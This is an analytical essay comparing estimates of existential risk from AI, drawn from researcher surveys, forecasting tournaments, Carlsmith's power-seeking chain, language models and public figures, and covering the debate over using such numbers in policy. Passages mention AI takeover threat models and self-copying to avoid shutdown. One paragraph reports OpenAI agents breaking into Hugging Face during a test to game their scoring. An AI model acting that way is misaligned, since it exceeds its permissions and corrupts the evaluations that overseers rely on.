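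The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. A journalist could truthfully report the answers to the general question as 5% (the median) or 16% (the mean), or report that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Although 68% of participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

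Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He told Scientific American that it encouraged baseless speculation because it did not specify how or when extinction would happen, or what the AI could do. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Van Erven's objection applies less to the question that produced the highest figures, which named loss of control as the cause.

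Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from 1,489 answers to the December 2024 survey. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania adds that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that there is no consensus for non-experts to defer to.

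Smartmania's description of the question mentions neither loss of control nor a deadline, which fits the general question from 2023. If it was the same question, the median doubled in just over a year while the mean rose by less than two points. A small shift in opinion could have this effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. In 2023 at least 41% of researchers answered 10% or more, so if about another 9% of researchers did the same, the median would rise from 5% to 10%.

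TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of MIRI, who described the new median as roughly a 10% chance "that this technology kills us all if we keep building it". But the researchers were asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, so some of them may have had in mind a future in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them. Scher also added the condition that development continues.

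Smaller surveys show the same division. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. But the most common choice for the main danger of the next ten years, named by 38%, was malicious use by people. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries how likely extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, was before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak.

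Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3% of researchers expressed existential concerns. This share could be mistaken for a low estimate of the risk, but it doesn't measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. Most of these researchers worried more about how people use today's systems, and someone can have that worry and still put extinction at 5% when asked for a probability in a survey.

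### What forecasters predicted

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had much longer to think. From June to October, superforecasters and experts made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their numbers. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. They scored well if they predicted those answers accurately. This rewards people who understand the range of opinion, but a participant can score well even if the whole group is wrong about AI.

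The Forecasting Research Institute used the same definition of a global catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) in the tournament and in LEAP, so the median forecasts for one caused by AI can be compared. The tournament figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, and the LEAP figures come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

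| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The LEAP experts answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The 2% is for the slow scenario and the 10% is for the rapid one, so neither is the panel's overall estimate. Someone who gave the slow scenario a 70% chance and the rapid one 30% would get an overall probability of 4.4%.

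In 2022, both groups thought extinction was much less likely than catastrophe. The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause this by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Participants who doubted that AI could kill everyone argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others replied that an AI might use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or technologies not yet invented, and would need to succeed only once.

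LEAP also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while members of the public gave 35%. The forecasters mostly expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Superforecasters thought such a disaster slightly more likely than experts did, so their low figures for catastrophe do not come from a general belief that AI is safe.

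Definitions of catastrophe can also fall between 50 and 800 million deaths. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey on AI and national security, set the threshold at 10 million deaths by 2050. 40% of respondents gave such a catastrophe at least a 5% chance, so the median estimate was below 5%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a lower threshold and a shorter deadline. Its 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, within five years if current trends continued. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance at 10% or more. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported this as a single 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm, but the combined chance depends on how far the risks overlap. If all 18 harms would happen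 together or not at all, it could be as low as 10%. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

LEAP's experts were less alarmed about the next few years. They gave a one-in-four chance that a major harm event, if one happens by 2050, comes by 2031. With a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, the overall chance of one by 2031 is about 16% (0.62 × 0.25). An event needs only 50 deaths, or the same $100 billion, to count.

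### Why the experts and superforecasters disagreed

In 2022, the superforecasters and the AI experts may have disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve. In the table of catastrophe forecasts, the superforecasters' answer for 2100 is close to the LEAP experts' answer for slow progress, while the AI experts' answer is close to the LEAP experts' answer for rapid progress.

After the tournament, the organisers asked many participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. According to Hadshar, the superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. This shared assumption reduced the gap between the groups from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the gap must have had another cause.

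The institute looked for that cause in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who strongly disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes this adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at the funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

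The two groups' forecasts changed little. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their figures gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement.

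According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the groups agreed that AI would become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to the danger.

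The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being in that time. The concerned group expected most of that risk to come before 2100, while the sceptics spread it across the centuries. Many sceptics described their own estimates of existential risk as worryingly high.

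The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, and the concerned group said it would worry less if years passed without such abilities appearing.

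In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Smartmania reports that they were mainly trying to learn how they were scored on the test and find a way around it. A sceptic could accept the incident as proof that agents can escape a test environment without accepting that they want lasting power.

These differences came from two starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of many large mammals, and that humans may be in those mammals' position once AI far surpasses human abilities. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

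Readers of the institute's summary argued about that last difference. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past need a longer argument, since sceptics can simply point out that nothing like it has happened. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument is probably not strong enough if it cannot persuade people with good forecasting records.

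### Multiplying Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known long argument about AI catastrophe is a 2021 report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. It concerns systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how gaining power would help them carry those plans out. Carlsmith divided the route to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the six estimates gives the overall probability. The higher estimates in the table show how much the result rises for someone who thinks the first five steps are more likely.

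| Step | Carlsmith | Running total | Higher estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 20.8% | 60% | 43.2% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do damage of, say, over $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% | 80% | 34.6% |
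| This grows until AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 60% | 20.7% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% | 19.7% |

Raising each of Carlsmith's first five estimates, by about 30% on average, increases the result from 5% to 20%, though none of the higher estimates would look extreme beside the originals. Multiplying only the first four original estimates gives about a 14% chance that power-seeking AI does very great damage by 2070, whether or not people regain control.

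The main objection to this method is that it invites what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any uncertain step a probability above 90%, so the more steps an analyst lists, the lower the final probability. Suppose an analyst gives each of five steps 80%, which multiplies to 33%. If she splits each step in two and gives all ten steps 80%, she gets 11% for the same event. To be consistent, she would have to give each half-step about 89%.

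When estimating the probability of a later step, people may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. By the fifth step, AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars' worth of damage. If people failed to prevent that, they may be bad at controlling AI, which should raise the probability of a further failure. Someone who estimates the fifth step without taking this into account will set its probability too low.

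Carlsmith's defenders can reply that both are errors in choosing the numbers, and that multiplication is correct if each estimate assumes the steps before it. Carlsmith gave his last step 95%, so he was not avoiding high probabilities. Two people can also use a chain to find where they disagree. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, for example, would accept that very capable AI is likely but give much lower figures for AI that seeks power and takes control.

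A forecaster can check for bias by also estimating the probability of each step needed for safety. The concerned participants summed up their position by saying that survival requires many things to go right. If it requires five things and each has an 80% chance, the probability of survival is 33% and the risk is 67%. Someone who gets a risk of 5% by multiplying the steps to disaster and 67% by multiplying the steps to safety holds inconsistent beliefs, and has to revise some estimates until the two calculations agree. Carlsmith's chain covers only AI that seeks power, so a figure for all AI catastrophes has to include other routes, such as people using AI to make a biological weapon.

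### Asking the AI models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, querying each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of human researchers.

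This close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent experts would be, because developers train the models on much of the same text, including published surveys about AI risk, and then shape how they answer. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect an average of what people have written. If someone has read the AI Impacts results and then gets an answer of 10% from a chatbot, that answer may just repeat the same evidence.

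Two results are hard to explain if the models are only echoing what people have written. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, about 7% for a typical model at the cheap end of the price range and 13% at the expensive end. Models that reasoned for longer kept nearly the same best guess but raised the upper limit of their estimates. Either result could still come from differences in training, and Kauk does not treat the answers as beliefs. The answers also show that a user who asks several chatbots for a second opinion will find more agreement than exists among people.

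### Figures from well-known individuals

Individuals influence one another's numbers too. In March 2024, Elon Musk put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% or 20% and said he probably agreed with Hinton. NDTV reports that in September 2026, shortly after Hubinger's post, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable to him. Three famous people who all say "about 10%" may therefore not have made independent estimates.

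*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes higher figures from two researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. The table lists what they and others have said.

| Person | Date | Outcome | Chance | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10% | Potentially within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None |
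| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI ends humanity | 10% or 20% | None |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | September 2025 | Everyone on Earth dies | Close to certain | If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Autumn 2026 | Human extinction | About 50% | None |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Autumn 2026 | Human extinction | At least 10% | None |
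| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | September 2026 | Human extinction | 70% | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Yann LeCun | Reported November 2026 | An unstoppable AI takeover | No figure; overblown | None |

Williams's figure of 70% over three years amounts to 33% a year if the risk is constant, compared with about 1% a year for Hinton's. Some of the difference comes from the condition Williams attaches to his figure, since he may think regulation or a slowdown is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares state their condition in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and don't forecast whether anyone will build it.

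LeCun gives no percentage. He thinks the biggest danger is that a few organisations capture AI and control the information everyone receives (quoted in TVW). Some definitions of existential catastrophe would include such control if it became permanent. We therefore can't infer from his low estimate of the chance of an AI takeover what probability he would give to all permanent losses of humanity's prospects.

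### Who is in each sample

The next table lists the main group estimates with Carlsmith's. "Disempowerment" is short for permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Sample | Number | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 1,489 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | None | 10% |
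| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 88 | Global catastrophe from AI | 2100 | None | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 30 | Global catastrophe from AI | 2100 | None | 12% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | 11 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | None | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 11 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | None | 20% |
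| LEAP experts, 2026 | Panel | Global catastrophe from AI | 2100 | Slow progress | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Panel | Global catastrophe from AI | 2100 | Rapid progress | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | Panel | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI | 2050 | None | 62% |
| Language models, 2026 | 241 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | None | None | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 1 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | 5% (his own estimate) |

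The 59 AI safety leaders answered before a summit on existential risk and agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their estimates ran from 5% to 95%, and the lowest matched the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers had invited people who built their careers around this danger, which people rarely do if they consider it negligible. The question also did not mention AI, so the 25% includes nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes. One participant put extinction below 10% and attributed the rest of their estimate to disempowerment.

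Who answers a survey can have an even larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject. Before it began, they answered a question that closely followed the general one from AI Impacts. Their median was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The Harvard question added that AI development would be "unimpeded", and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys, but much of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

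The interviews in which Irving and Nanda gave their figures have the same weakness. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative. Smartmania reports that members of safety teams are over-represented and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her salary.

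The large surveys of AI researchers include many people who do not work on safety, so they are a better guide to opinion in the field. Even in this broader group, Grace and colleagues found that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. The danger may look greater on closer study, or people who already fear AI may spend more time thinking about it. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

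Superforecasters were selected differently, for their accuracy on questions about the next year or two, where expecting no dramatic change is usually right. That expectation could make them underestimate the risk of an unprecedented event, or it could keep them from being misled by a persuasive story. Among both superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament, those who did best at predicting other participants' forecasts (reciprocal scoring) gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored experts only at predicting other superforecasters, whom they may have known better.

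Other capable forecasters have given much higher estimates. According to a comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 13 members of the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came before such AI existed. That is above the median of the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, so forecasting skill does not by itself lead to a low estimate.

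A median of 5% or 10% describes only the people who were willing to give a number. Some of the experts whom Svenska Dagbladet approached said that far too little is known for anyone to make an estimate. A survey can report their view in words, as the newspaper's did.

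## Whether the public should be given a number

The experts who refused to give *Svenska Dagbladet* a percentage took one side in a wider dispute. Some people think anyone who fears an AI catastrophe should say how likely they think it is. Others reply that nobody can justify such a percentage, so it misleads the public and gives governments no proper basis for a law. A third group would still give numbers, but for smaller disasters that people could observe, or separately for each scenario of AI progress.

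### What a number adds to a warning

In the *Financial Times* in September 2026, the economist Tim Harford recalled how the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the research on superforecasters, noticed that experts often make forecasts too vague to turn out wrong. Someone might warn that a country could soon face a currency crisis, without defining a crisis or giving a deadline. Tetlock solved this by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting is not a satisfactory test when the forecast is that everyone will die.

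A number can still be useful before anyone can check it. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger observes that politicians debating AI risk assume it is large enough to matter but rarely say how large they think it is. He wants published figures to start from, so that someone who is much less worried than the experts can say so and explain what she thinks they have missed. Economists have used regular surveys of professional forecasters in this way since the 1960s to track expectations about inflation and growth.

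Economists soon learn the actual inflation rate, so they can tell which forecasters to trust. Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction this way, and Karger acknowledges that researchers don't know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. But comparing two people's estimates can show how much they disagree, even if both are wrong.

Numbers also make contradictions visible. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, then at Metaculus, imagines two people discussing an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. One gives the attack a 1% chance and says it would raise her estimate of existential risk from AI from one in a million to one in a thousand. Those figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times her current estimate. The other person gives the attack an 80% chance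 and would move only from 10% to 10.2%. Hickman uses the example to show how much people can learn from each other's expected changes of mind.

However, the first person's figures cannot all be right. If there is a 1% chance that she will end up putting the risk at one in a thousand, her estimate today should be at least one in 100,000, which is ten times what she claims. Nobody could have spotted this mistake if she had only called the risk "negligible".

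Another reason to state a number is that people exposed to a danger have a claim to know how likely its makers think it is. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times, in *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), that the people carrying most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions, and compared AI executives to bankers before the 2008 crisis. Véliz thinks the forecasts are guesses, and that their wide range shows how little the forecasters know. Still, a patient facing an operation that no surgeon has ever performed would want to know whether her surgeon puts the chance of death at 1% or 50%, because the answer would help her decide whether the surgeon should be operating.

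A figure used like this is evidence about the people building AI, but it may still be a poor guide to the danger. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, thinks listeners cannot be expected to tell the difference, so they take the figure for an expert estimate. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but no one has similar evidence for extinction by AI. Gold wants insiders to warn people and explain how things could go wrong without giving a number.

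Valentine shows that each way of rewording the warning has a drawback. A researcher can explain that no good model exists and that colleagues disagree, then give her figure, but people who quote her will often drop the explanation. "A small but serious chance" leaves out her estimate. A survey median is accurate but is not her own opinion. If she refuses to give a figure and says only that the risk is far too high, listeners learn little.

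### The case against governments using p(doom)

Narayanan and Kapoor, the two Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, object mainly to what governments might do with these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, would harm companies and individuals who benefit from them, and the government would owe them an explanation. A probability alone does not provide one. If two people said there was an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, anyone would ask for their evidence.

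An insurer can explain its estimate of a driver's risk by pointing to the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, and in car insurance a different choice might change the estimate by 20%. For an event such as Greece leaving the euro, Tetlock suggests looking at failed negotiations or at countries that have left international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

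A probability can also come from a reliable theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency lets them estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI needs by assuming that it needs as much as the human brain, but this assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroids and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI.

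Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, after months of trying to persuade one another, a quarter of AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it at about a hundredth of that or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found speculation instead of quantitative models. One suggestion was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Combining such forecasts, which Shendruk says produces "a single baseless number", doesn't help if the forecasters share biases.

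### Whether anyone can have a track record on extinction

People sometimes trust forecasters who cannot fully explain their numbers because those forecasters have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record also fails to justify forecasts of extinction. A forecaster's excellent record on elections would not make her claim that aliens will land within a year more believable, because the two subjects have too little in common.

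They add that a track record may not reveal whether a forecaster exaggerates the chance of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1%, even for an event whose true chance is one in a million. The first is the better forecaster, but the second scores only slightly worse. To be 95% sure of seeing the difference, we would need about a hundred million forecasts from each under one common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under another, the Brier score.

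Those totals apply if the two forecasters answer different sets of questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would affect both scores equally and cancel out. The logarithmic score would then need only about 100,000 questions, or around 1,000 if every event had a true chance below 1%. Larger exaggerations can be detected with fewer questions. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events, and her figures are right, there is only a 5% chance that none of them will happen.

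In principle, researchers can detect exaggerated forecasts of rare events by asking hundreds of independent questions. But they cannot ask that many about AI catastrophes, and a test on floods or coups would show only whether someone is good at forecasting those events. The main obstacle is the lack of comparable cases. The tournament's reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, does not remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the published medians to influence later forecasts, so future estimates may agree more closely without any new evidence.

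They suspect that the existing figures are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction, and a high p(doom) can show commitment to the cause. They also point to the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. It also rewards an unsure forecaster for reporting the mean of her range.

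Reporting the mean is not an error, however. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The middle value is 0.1%, but her overall probability is the mean, about 3.4%, because she sees a one-in-three chance that the danger is as high as 10%. The other sources of bias are plausible, but they could be outweighed by reasons why forecasts might be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor leave those reasons aside, arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for lawmaking, but it doesn't help determine whether 10% is too high.

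### Replies, and the limits of the objection

Hickman wrote her essay in reply to this argument. She notes that nuclear escalation also lacks a good reference class, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons, yet governments have to think about how likely it is. She also defends forecasts of unusual events with an example from Metaculus. In December 2021 its forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45% on 28 January 2022 and jumped to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

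This is good evidence that a group's probability estimate can track events better than confident commentary. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because Russia had already seized Crimea in 2014, troop movements gave forecasters new information every week, and forecasters learned the outcome within months.

Hickman's other reply is harder to dismiss. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. That is also a forecast, and Hickman asks how much the risk would rise. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and she asks what range they mean. The range matters because a policy chosen because it helps when the risk is negligible might do far too little if the risk is 10%.

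The argument from legitimacy also allows governments to act for reasons other than a number. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon in case they carried lunar germs, although nobody had ever observed any. It could explain how an infection might spread and why a few weeks of isolation was a small burden. A government could similarly defend a rule on AI testing by describing how OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

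When Narayanan and Kapoor reposted *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in October 2026, they wrote in a new introduction that quantitative forecasts are usually a good thing, but that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They added that forecasters do not mean to mislead and that the essay is not meant to stop safety advocates from using probabilities. They address the people who receive the numbers, especially policymakers.

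Researchers who study human extinction have similar complaints about their own field. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* finds that researchers often repeat estimates from poorly applied methods when more robust ones exist. It also finds that no method is best for every purpose and recommends wider use of structured ways of questioning experts.

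### What p(doom) leaves out

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want to drop the term "p(doom)". In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King writes that it can mean the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, soon after AGI arrives, or soon after superintelligence arrives. He says there are about ten more meanings. Two people who argue over the figure may therefore be disagreeing about whether language models can lead to AGI, how quickly AGI would become superintelligence, or how hard alignment is.

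King mentions another ambiguity that remains even with a precise definition. A person can report what her own reasoning suggests or what she believes after allowing for the chance that she is wrong. If her arguments lead to 60%, but she gives equal weight to colleagues who say 2%, her final estimate is 31%. She could give either 60% or 31% as her p(doom) in an interview.

King's practical objection is that most people find explicit probabilities strange. When someone uses an unfamiliar way of speaking to support an unfamiliar claim, listeners tend to reject both. Campaigners persuaded the public to take climate change, nuclear war and asteroids seriously while mostly keeping numerical estimates for academic work. He recommends telling a general audience that we are gambling with our lives on an unproven technology, and keeping precise probabilities for people who are used to them.

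Harford wonders whether the "ritual exchange" of p(doom) estimates starts serious conversations about regulating AI or helps people avoid them. A commenter on *In partial defence of p(doom)* supports asking for the number because one quick question separates people who answer below 1%, 20% and above 90%, and the questioner can then ask them to clarify. This works in a conversation, but someone who reads the number in a headline can't ask for clarification.

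King's readers pointed out that p(doom) also leaves out how people respond to it. A single figure can make the danger sound fixed, though laws and safety research might change it. Suppose the risk is 2% with strict regulation and 20% without, and a forecaster thinks strict regulation is 90% likely. Her overall estimate is 3.8%. If a government decided from that estimate that strict regulation was unnecessary and didn't adopt it, the risk would be 20%. A reader of Hanania's article similarly points out that some optimistic forecasts may already assume that governments will step in.

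Others object to the forecast itself, whether or not it comes with a number. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and is now the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, told CNN that scientific claims must be falsifiable, so that people can prove or disprove them. The report, which Scripps News carried in September 2026, also quotes Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon. He accepts loose talk of superintelligence in a debate, but wants lawmakers to rely on physical evidence and measurable consequences. He notes that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available, yet law enforcement and controls on materials have kept such weapons rare.

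Soares replies that a superintelligence would find methods humans cannot imagine, so the details of any particular attack do not matter. This makes his forecast very hard to test, because if a critic shows that one route to extinction would fail, Soares can answer that the AI would choose another. But the opposite claim, that no AI could find a way, is equally hard to test. Engineers who estimate the chance of a meltdown at a new reactor face a milder version of this problem. They cannot wait for meltdowns, so they test pumps and valves and combine the failure rates. Khlaaf's objection therefore applies most strongly to estimates that nobody has divided into testable parts.

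### What a decade without a catastrophe would show

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% per decade and another puts it at 1%, and a listener finds them equally credible. Ten years pass without a catastrophe. The first forecaster had given that result a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the odds between them go from 1:1 to 0.90:0.99. The listener's confidence in the first forecaster falls only from 50% to 47.6%, which is too little to settle who is right. She would need about 31 decades without a catastrophe to become 95% confident in the lower figure.

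Survival is stronger evidence about extreme forecasts than about moderate ones. Marcus Williams, for example, gives a 70% chance of extinction within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. A forecaster who says 1% per decade would give about 0.3% for the same three years. If those years passed safely without regulation or a slowdown, someone who had been evenly split between the two forecasts would have about 23% confidence in Williams's. If governments or companies did slow development, his forecast would not be tested.

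When the danger comes from a future system, surviving the years before that system exists is almost no evidence about the danger. Hubinger thinks present models pose little risk, so he would expect several safe years with similar models.

Survival is also the only outcome anyone could observe after a forecast of extinction. Shendruk remarks that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. Their record could not be different, because nobody would be left to note that a prediction had come true. Forecasts of a global catastrophe do not have this problem, since most people might survive and could compare the forecasts with what happened.

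We can learn more from the same decade if the forecast is split into parts. Suppose both forecasters think AGI would have a 20% chance of causing catastrophe within the decade if it arrived, but one thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving and the other thinks 5%. Their overall figures are again 10% and 1%.

| What the listener observes | Odds, 10% forecaster to 1% forecaster | Confidence in the 10% forecaster |
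|---|---|---|
| Only that no catastrophe happened | 0.90 to 0.99 | 47.6% |
| AGI did not arrive | 0.50 to 0.95 | 34.5% |
| AGI arrived, with no catastrophe | 0.40 to 0.04 | 90.9% |

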